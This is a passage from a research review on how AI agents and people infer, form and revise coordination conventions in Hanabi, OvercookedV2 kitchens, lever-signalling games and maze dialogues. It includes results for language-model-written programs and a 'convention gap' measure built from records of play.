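The first term falls as the network improves in self-play. In the second term, $a_{\text{code}}$ is the move the program would make after the history $\tau$, and $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability that the network makes the same move. The penalty before weighting is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.2, so the network could still choose a different move from the program's when that move was clearly better.

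In two-player games, the network that learned from GPT-6 Astra's program outscored the program with every kind of partner. Its scores were about 3 points higher across separate runs, 4 with the AH2AC2 bots and 2 with the Will-Hanabi bot. The network also scored higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than that bot does with itself, so it had learned to use the conventions more skilfully than the bot.

This advantage did not hold for every group size. In five-player games, the network still scored higher than the program across separate runs (23.03 to 21.64), but the program scored higher with the Will-Hanabi bot (20.91 to 20.03). Playing better with similar networks again did not mean following the bot's conventions better.

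## Tests of whether agents can revise a convention during play

Chirra and colleagues gave their agents written Hanabi conventions that stayed the same for the whole game. An agent without written conventions may have to infer, form or replace a convention while playing, and these are different abilities. A visitor abroad can infer from the first few cars that people drive on the left. Two people who meet head-on in a corridor have no convention to infer, so they have to form one. If the country later switches to driving on the right, the visitor has to replace a habit that used to work.

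An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. A driver who copies the first car he sees and never checks again has inferred the convention correctly, but will crash when it changes.

### Inferring a partner's convention

Ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent joins partners it did not train with, is mainly concerned with inference. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to work by Stone and colleagues in 2010. A common approach is to train the agent with a set of partners whose strategies are fixed, then test it with others. The agent's network has a memory, so it can adjust to what a partner has done so far without further training.

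Training partners may cover only a few of the possible conventions. Hammond and colleagues therefore reuse the relabellings from other-play for a different purpose. Their agent $\pi_A$ learns by

$$\pi_A^* = \arg\max_{\pi_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_j \sim \Pi,\; \phi \sim \Phi}\left[J\big(\phi(\pi_A), \pi_j\big)\right],$$

where $\pi_j$ is a partner from the training set $\Pi$, and $\phi$ is a random relabelling from the game's symmetries $\Phi$. To the agent, it looks as if the partner's convention had been relabelled. In other-play, the partner is a relabelled copy of the agent itself, so both learn to avoid arbitrary codes. Here the partner keeps its code, and the agent gains by finding out which code it is.

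Hammond and colleagues tested relabelled training in a two-round game with ten equally good levers, in which each player sees the other's first pull before making the second. It helped agents coordinate with unfamiliar partners. In Hanabi, it raised scores with partners not seen in training by up to 17 percent. Both games reward an agent for adapting to its partner, but neither requires it to persuade the partner to change.

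*On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2021) splits what an agent learns into two parts. One part represents the rules of the task and stays the same for every partner. The other represents the conventions of one partner, and the agent learns it afresh when the partner changes. The agent doesn't have to relearn the task with a new partner, but it needs repeated play to learn that partner's conventions.

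An agent that always fits in may also settle for a poor convention. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) gives the example of a new chef who could either accept the kitchen's division of work or propose a better one. Whether the proposal is worthwhile depends on what the other cooks can do. Suppose the current convention earns 6 points a round and a better one would earn 10. If the partner doesn't follow at once, trying the better one loses that round's 6 points. With eleven rounds left, the attempt may then gain 4 points in each of the remaining ten, so it is worth making if the partner has more than a 15 percent chance of following.

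Sriraman and colleagues train partners in stages to teach agents this judgement. They first group self-play agents into conventions by how well the agents score with each other. They then train more flexible partners, each able to follow only some of these conventions. The final agent isn't told in advance which conventions a partner can follow, so it has to try a better one to find out whether the partner follows.

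The resulting agents did better than agents from several earlier methods when paired with test partners who could follow more than one convention, which is the kind of partner the method prepares them for. A person whose convention never arose in the original self-play would be a harder test.

### When caution prevents a convention from forming

The ten-round game Ad-Hoc Conventions shows how many points players can lose by under-coordinating. Guessing and revealing have the same payoffs as in Cat and Dog, but Bob chooses between a red and a blue lever, and Alice signals with a square or a circle. If Alice reveals the lever in every round, they earn 50 points in total.

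Suppose instead that Alice shows a square for red in the first round and Bob guesses. He is right half the time, so the round is worth 0 on average, but both players learn from the result what the square meant. If they keep that code, they earn 90 points in the other nine rounds. Over $n$ rounds, this plan earns $10(n-1)$ on average and revealing earns $5n$, so building a code is better in any game of more than two rounds.

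Hayler and colleagues point out that off-belief learning would miss this opportunity because it treats past signals as random. Even if a square has stood for red five times in a row, an agent using this method learns nothing from the next square.

The written principles of Hayler and colleagues likewise kept text agents at the safe 50 points. The effect is clearest in the version of the game where Alice cannot see which shape her signal produces. The players can't rely on the order of the labels there, so a high total is better evidence that they built a code during the game. Without the principles, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 82 points and two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 77, so the models could form a convention with a copy of themselves. The principles stopped them from doing so, and both averages fell to about 50.

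Code agents given the principles also fell short of the safe total. In the ordinary version, the principles raised the average score only from 25 to 36 when programs from different models played together, and lowered it from 76 to 40 when separate programs from the same model did.

Hayler and colleagues consider under-coordination the less serious fault, because relying on a code that the partner doesn't share can be catastrophic. That is reasonable when there is only one round or when a mistake would do serious harm. In a ten-round game with these payoffs, however, refusing to experiment gives up about 40 points.

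### Two kitchens where the cooks must build a code

OvercookedV2's two "test-time protocol formation" kitchens have no button that reveals the recipe, so the cooks don't have that safe option. They find out whether a code works only when they deliver a dish.

Gessler and colleagues expected off-belief learning to struggle here because no signal has a guaranteed meaning it can rely on. When their self-play agents met partners from other training runs, some stalled completely and others kept delivering the wrong dish. Reversing how they interpreted the partner's signals might have solved the problem, but they had never needed to do so in training.

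The table gives average scores with an agent's own partner, then scores between separate runs. Chirra and colleagues added the results for the language models' programs and for two more methods of training with varied partners, MEP (unpredictable partners) and GAMMA (partners generated by a statistical model).

| Method or model | Simple kitchen | Wide kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 145 / −81 | 194 / −30 |
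| Varied starting states | 161 / −55 | 137 / −12 |
| Other-play | 121 / −3 | 175 / −11 |
| Fictitious co-play | 35 / 6 | 95 / 23 |
| MEP | 7 / 4 | 12 / 10 |
| GAMMA | 4 / 7 | 24 / 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54 / 8 | 67 / 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76 / 57 | 113 / 73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 127 / 33 | 195 / 195 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 149 / 95 | 188 / 178 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 111 / 53 | 102 / 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 180 / 155 | 214 / 202 |
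| Claude Opus 5 | 172 / 168 | 209 / 120 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 161 / 155 | 214 / 177 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 174 / 172 | 231 / 218 |

In the simple kitchen, the scores of Claude Fable 5.1's programs barely dropped with strangers, while those of self-play agents fell from 145 to −81. Two other models' scores dropped sharply with strangers in one kitchen and not at all in the other. The drop came in the simple kitchen for GPT-5.5 and in the wide kitchen for Claude Opus 5.

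Chirra and colleagues take the high scores as evidence that the programs adapt to each other during play, but separate programs may also score well because they start with the same code. One GPT-6 Astra program, for instance, first tries signals whose positions match the kitchen's layout, and another program might well do the same. Making the two programs start with opposite codes would test whether they adapt, because they could no longer rely on a shared first guess.

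### How the programs notice a failure

The programs' code is better evidence of what they can do. A Claude Fable 5.1 program for the wide kitchen can infer a partner's convention but not revise its own. The cook who sees the recipe stands on the left for one dish and on the right for the other, and never changes this rule. The other cook starts with 17 possible explanations of its partner's behaviour, including that the partner is giving no useful signal, and updates their probabilities based on how the partner's position and direction change around each delivery.

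In another Claude Fable 5.1 program, for the simple kitchen, the sender can change the code. It puts an object on the top counter for one dish. For the other dish, it starts with objects on both the middle and bottom counters, and can switch to using only one of them. Two kinds of evidence trigger a switch:

- The signal is complete, but the pot has stayed empty for 20 time steps.
- The signal has been in place for 10 steps, and the partner starts cooking with the wrong ingredient.

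The sender may switch at most four times in a game, which keeps it from changing codes endlessly.

GPT-6 Astra wrote a program in which both cooks can revise a code. One cook, the sender, records which ingredient its partner used after each signal and repeats the signals that worked. If a familiar signal leads to a different ingredient, the sender clears its record and starts again. If the signal changes after cooking has begun and no recent delivery explains the change, the other cook takes this to mean that it is making the wrong dish and can put that dish aside.

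In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote its own practice partners. Several could not read a signal made of two objects, so the model added a rule for switching codes. Slow partners also leave the pot empty for a long time, so the model then checked whether they would trigger the rule by mistake. Partners working at half speed scored about 102 to 104 with the program, and the model recorded no harmful false switches.

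A limit on deliveries made without a signal was meant to reduce losses with partners who never signal, but with one partner who did signal, it lowered the score from 165 to 153. The program also still could not interpret partners who signalled by the number of objects.

### Agreeing on a format through dialogue

Agents that share a language can discuss a convention instead of discovering it by trial and error. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested this with mazes on a six-by-six grid. Two agents each received a map with about half the squares hidden. Together the maps showed the whole maze, and the agents had to agree on every move. The researchers prescribed only a phrase to end the task, so the agents had to decide how to describe squares and moves.

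A separate model extracted the agreed route from the conversation. The score was the share of the shortest route's length that the agents had covered by their last valid position. If the goal was eight steps away at the start and two at the end, they scored 0.75.

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models, each alone and paired with a copy of itself. Nearly all did reliably worse in pairs. Only about a third did worse when working alone with both partial maps, so having to combine the maps does not explain most of the drop.

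A conversation between two copies of Grok 3 shows how conflicting conventions can go unnoticed. The first agent gave each square's coordinates as row then column but didn't state the order. The second read them as column then row. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which are the same in either order, so the agents seemed to agree until they discussed other squares.

Stronger collaborators often prevented such conflicts in their first message. OpenAI's o3 defined a coordinate system, confirmed the starting square and asked for the missing information. GPT-4.1-mini explained the map's symbols but did not propose a way to name squares. In a larger sample of conversations, pairs that did more to establish shared meanings scored higher, even after the researchers controlled for model family and route length.

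Davidson and colleagues also let a stronger model begin a conversation and then handed its side to a weaker one after two to eight turns. This closed much of the gap. Following a format may be easier for a weak model than proposing one, but the stronger model had also done part of the task before the handover. These models are now old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

The maze test measures whether agents can form a convention, and it lets them repair one if they notice a misunderstanding. A low score does not show whether the agents never noticed the misunderstanding or noticed it but could not agree on a fix.

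### A partner who changes the code midway

Replacing a convention is hard because, after a single failure, the partner may have changed the code or made a mistake. Suppose Alice and Bob play 20 rounds of the lever-and-shape game and already share a code. Alice sends the wrong signal by accident in rounds 3 and 7, and reverses the code for good from round 11. Bob sees after every guess whether he was right. The table shows how well they do if he reverses his interpretation after different numbers of failures.

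| When Bob switches | Extra mistakes after Alice's slips | Mistakes after her change | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 10 | −40 |
| After one failure | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| After two in a row | 0 | 2 | 120 |
| After three in a row | 0 | 3 | 100 |

If Bob switches after one failure, each of Alice's slips leads to a second mistake, because he abandons a code she still uses. If he waits for three failures, he ignores the slips but adjusts late to the real change. Either way, they earn no more than if Alice had revealed the lever every time. The best rule depends on the partner. If Alice never slipped, switching after one failure would earn 180 points, compared with 160 for switching after two.

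Another GPT-6 Astra program for the simple kitchen uses probabilities instead of counting failures. It treats each dish the partner starts as 49 times as likely under a code that predicts that dish as under one that predicts the other dish. In a simplified version with only two codes, equally likely at first, ordinary updating would need six contrary dishes to favour code B after five dishes that fit code A.

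The program avoids this delay by mixing 15 percent of its original belief back in before each update. Its confidence in code A then never exceeds 92.5 percent before it sees the next dish. One contrary dish lowers that to

$$\frac{0.925 \times 0.02}{0.925 \times 0.02 + 0.075 \times 0.98} \approx 0.20,$$

so it now favours code B by four to one. The program would adjust quickly to a real change, but one slip could mislead it. The full program considers more than two codes, so its exact response would differ.

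Both calculations assume that only one partner adapts. If Alice and Bob both reverse their codes after the same failure, the codes still won't match and they will fail again. Either one of them has to keep their code, or both must recognise the same third code as the next one to try.

No partner in the games scored above abandons a working code of its own accord. The half-speed partners tested whether a program switches too soon, but not whether it switches too late. A direct test would let two agents establish a code, reverse one side's code at a point the other could not predict, and count the rounds until they recovered. It would also need games in which the partner made occasional mistakes but kept the code, because an agent that switches after every failure would otherwise look best.

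## Records of human and AI play in Hanabi

Researchers can find a convention by breaking it, for example by swapping a partner or reversing a code. They can also find one in ordinary records of play, if players succeed more often than the literal content of their hints would allow. Fukushima and colleagues based a measure on this idea for Hanabi, where a program can calculate exactly how risky each play was.

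### The convention gap

Whenever a player plays a card, the program considers every hand he could be holding, given the hints so far and the cards he can see. It then works out the probability that the play will fail. The convention gap is the average of these predictions minus the share of plays that really failed:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i.$$

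$N$ is the number of plays, $\hat{p}_i$ is the predicted probability that play $i$ fails, and $y_i$ is 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded.

In an example from the paper, a player knows from hints that a card is red or blue and that its rank is from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so the card could be played only if it is a red 2 or a blue 4. The table shows how many copies of each card the player can't see.

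| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Blue** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If the player has no hints about his other cards, his card is equally likely to be any of these eight. Three of them would be a successful play, so the predicted probability of failure is 5/8. If players in this position failed only one time in eight, the gap between the predicted and actual failure rates for these plays would be 50 percentage points.

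### When the gap must be zero

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games under three conditions:

1. The shuffle is fair.
2. The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through their literal result, such as which cards a hint points to.
3. The player uses nothing but the record of the game.

To see why, let $z$ be any order of the deck that fits the record $h$. Its probability is

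$$P(z \mid h) \propto P(z)\,P(c \mid z)\,P(a \mid z),$$

where $c$ stands for the partner's choices and $a$ for the player's own. Each condition makes one of the three factors the same for every order that fits. All these orders therefore remain equally likely, and counting them gives the true probability of failure. In a simulation of about two million plays that met the conditions, the gap was −0.01 points.

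If the first and third conditions hold, a nonzero gap shows that the partner's choices revealed something beyond their literal content. A gap can arise without a shared convention if, for example, a partner prefers to hint at playable cards and the player notices that hinted cards can usually be played. In one simulation, a program that plays whatever card its partner points to reached a gap of 15.5 points with a partner that hints at playable cards. With human players, private chat could also produce a gap by giving them information that is not in the record.

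A gap of zero is just as ambiguous, because a player who plays only cards that are certain to fit has no gap, no matter how informative the partner's choices are.

### People, programs and trained agents

The table shows results for three collections of games and for the lowest and highest levels of off-belief learning, which starts from grounded play and adds conventions level by level. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

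| Players | Plays | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| People with an AI partner | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | 16.4 |
| Two rule-based programs | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 22,791 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24,871 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |

Pairs of people took risks that would have been reckless if hints had only their literal meaning. They often passed over the card that looked safest on a literal reading, which would have failed 15.6 percent of the time, three times as often as the card they played instead.

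The rule-based programs had almost no gap mainly because they were cautious. In 82 percent of their plays, the card was certain to fit. The off-belief agents took more risks at each level, yet from level 2 upwards they failed only 2 to 3 percent of the time.

When people played cards that no hint had pointed to, they failed much more often with AI partners than with human ones. Such plays failed 22 percent of the time with a human partner (69 percent predicted) and 84 percent of the time with an AI partner (72 percent predicted). Some of these people may have over-coordinated by reading a meaning into the AI's moves that wasn't there. However, an AI's tendency to hint at playable cards could also contribute to the failures, if it has one, because the cards it doesn't hint at would be less likely to be playable than the literal count suggests.

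The different groups came from different websites and experiments, so the 10-point difference between human and AI partners may partly reflect who was playing.

### The same people with three AI partners

The games with AI partners allow a fairer comparison. They come from a 2017 experiment by Markus Eger and colleagues, in which 228 people played with one of three programs, drawn at random for each game:

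- **Outer** gives hints that add information the person lacks.
- **Intentional** chooses each hint for the action it wants the person to take.
- **Full** does the same, and also treats the person's hints as signals to play or discard.

The table shows how people's own plays turned out with each program.

| Partner | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
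| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |

People took about the same literal risk with all three partners (Outer, Intentional and Full) but failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. Differences between participants do not explain this. All 22 participants who had played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap between literal risk and failure rate with Full. Of the 21 who had played that many with both Intentional and Outer, 20 had a larger gap with Intentional. Two enthusiasts made 53 percent of the human plays, but the result was similar when every participant counted equally.

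The hints probably explain most of the difference. Outer's hints pointed to playable cards 44 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for Full and 59 percent for Intentional. When people played a card straight after a hint, they failed 31 percent of the time with Outer and about 8 percent with the others. People could have produced these results by treating every hint as an invitation to play, without working out how each program chose its hints.

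A larger gap does not always mean better play. Full's own plays had a gap of 16.9 points but failed 15 percent of the time, because it acted on its interpretation of people's hints. Intentional and Outer played almost only cards they were certain were playable, so they rarely failed and had no gap.

### Hints that point to a different card

Fukushima and Puphal's *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* breaks the gap down by situation to find which conventions people and off-belief agents share. The agents rely mostly on the convention that a colour hint means "play this card". Cards that level 5 played right after such a hint should have failed 41 percent of the time but failed less than 1 percent of the time. This difference accounts for three quarters of level 5's total gap. People have almost exactly the same gap in this situation, though that situation makes up a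 smaller share of their plays.

The same convention harms level 5 when its partner doesn't follow it. With a level 1 partner, level 5 kept playing cards straight after colour hints, and 13 percent of these plays failed. The pair averaged 19.3 points, compared with 21.1 for two level 1 agents. This is over-coordination, since level 5 would have done better to take the hints literally.

People and agents differ most when a hint points to one card and the player responds by playing another. The table compares plays made immediately after a hint that points to one card.

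| | People | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all plays, after a colour hint | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Gap after a colour hint | 61.3 | 13.7 |
| Share of all plays, after a rank hint | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Gap after a rank hint | 41.1 | 10.3 |

In one pattern, people responded to a colour hint by playing a card that neither that hint nor any earlier one had pointed to. These plays should have failed 70 percent of the time but failed only 6 percent. The pattern matches the finesse, one of the H-group conventions.

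Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief agents may be unable to learn to use a hint about one card to refer to another. If agents at one level never use hints this way, agents at the next level have no reason to interpret them this way. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing how the agents train.

People relied more on unstated meaning than the level 5 agents did, but they averaged only 18.5 points to the agents' 24.2, so greater skill does not explain the difference.

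### Blocking the agents' conventions

Fukushima and Puphal tested whether the conventions that contribute most to the gap are also essential to the team. In the eight situations that contributed most to level 5's gap, they made any agent that was about to play a card take its next-best action instead. Every version of the test used the same 1,000 decks.

Blocking the situations one at a time had little effect. The largest single loss was 0.39 points, and blocking random plays equally often lowered the score by 0.27, so most of that loss came from the interruption itself. Blocking all eight situations together lowered the score by 1.84 points, compared with a total of 0.77 for the eight separate losses.

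The likely reason is that the agents could still use the same information in another way. When the researchers blocked only immediate plays after a colour hint, the agents often played the same card a turn later, and the team's score fell by 2.0 points. When the researchers stopped the agents from ever playing a card that had received only colour hints, the score fell by 5.8 points.

The difference between 1.84 and 0.77 somewhat overstates how much the conventions can replace each other. A play that moves out of one blocked situation may run into another, so the joint block also interrupts the agents more often. Fukushima and Puphal's estimate implies that random interruptions at that rate would alone lower the score by about one point, although the rate is outside the range they tested. The agents also could not retrain, and a pair that could adapt would probably lose fewer points.

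### Players who learned their conventions from a community

The human pairs played on hanab.live. Fukushima and colleagues started with the site's 1,500 most recent suitable games and removed unfinished games and suspected bots, which left 425 games played by 155 people. The site's community publishes and teaches the H-group conventions, so the 26-point gap was measured among people who had mostly learned a common system. The gap might be much smaller among casual players.

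Teaching may also explain why experience with a particular partner mattered little. The gap was 26.6 points for pairs with at least five games together in the sample, and 22.1 for pairs with only one game together, whose members rarely appeared elsewhere in the sample. Like Lewis's two American drivers, these players could rely on precedents they had not set together. But the sample covers only nine days, so some of the pairs with one game may have played together before.

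A second collection of 1,858 games, none of them in the first, had a similar gap of 27.6 points. The pattern across situations also matched closely, including the large gaps for hints that point to a different card. But these games came from the same website and community, so they confirm the measurement but don't show that other people play this way.

Leaving out unfinished games could also bias the result. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) notes that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach. In the hanab.live sample, the gap was slightly larger in unfinished games (28.5 points) than in finished ones, so leaving them out did not inflate the result.

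Artificial stand-ins for people can also lose rare conventions. Fukushima and Puphal trained a network to copy moves from 1,700 human games. It learned to respond to fresh colour hints, but its gap for colour hints that point to a different card was −5.7 points, compared with 61.3 for people. A network trained on the same number of level 5 games kept most of the conventions in those games, so the method can work when a convention is common in the data. Fukushima and Puphal did not test whether the AH2AC2 bots, which learned from far more games and had further training, keep the rare conventions.

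### Scores and preferences

Records of play show whether a team succeeded but not whether the person would choose the same partner again. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) examined both questions with 29 adults. Each played three games with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules, and three with an other-play agent, without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ reliably, but the players clearly preferred SmartBot. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, the players found the trained agent unpredictable and untrustworthy even when the team scored well.

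That study compared only two agents, so it could not show whether people dislike trained agents in general. A larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), suggests that they don't. In it, 241 people each played four games with each of two agents drawn from a set of eight. They gave off-belief agents some of the highest ratings for teamwork. They gave other-play agents low ratings, although these had the highest average score of the eight in games with a range of other AI agents.

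The participants earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score, yet the correlation between a team's score and the person's rating of the agent was only 0.20, excluding an agent that moved at random. Measures taken from games between AI agents also predicted the ratings poorly, and the best had a correlation of 0.33.

Moves that look like obvious mistakes may explain some of the difference. Participants could press a button whenever a move seemed questionable. In 43 percent of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the information in the game already showed that the card could not fit. An agent may have a reason for such a move that the person cannot see, but the move still looks like an error. Siu and colleagues also estimate that ratings fall by 9 points out of 35 for each extra percentage point of moves in which an agent discards a card it should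 know is playable. However, apart from the random one, the agents differed by only about half a percentage point on this measure, so the estimate extrapolates well beyond the data.

In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues asked 94 students to play two games each with another person, a rule-based program and a trained agent. The agent had trained only with the rule-based program, so it was likely to have trouble with anyone else. On a scale from 1 to 6, the students rated the person's cooperativeness at 4.1, the program's at 3.7 and the trained agent's at 2.4.

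After the games but before giving their ratings, the students learned whether their partner was human. This could explain the small difference in ratings between the person and the program, but not the large one between the two artificial partners. The students rated their own contribution at 4.5 to 4.7 with all three partners. Like the students in Weber and Camerer's merged groups, they may have blamed poor coordination mainly on their partner.
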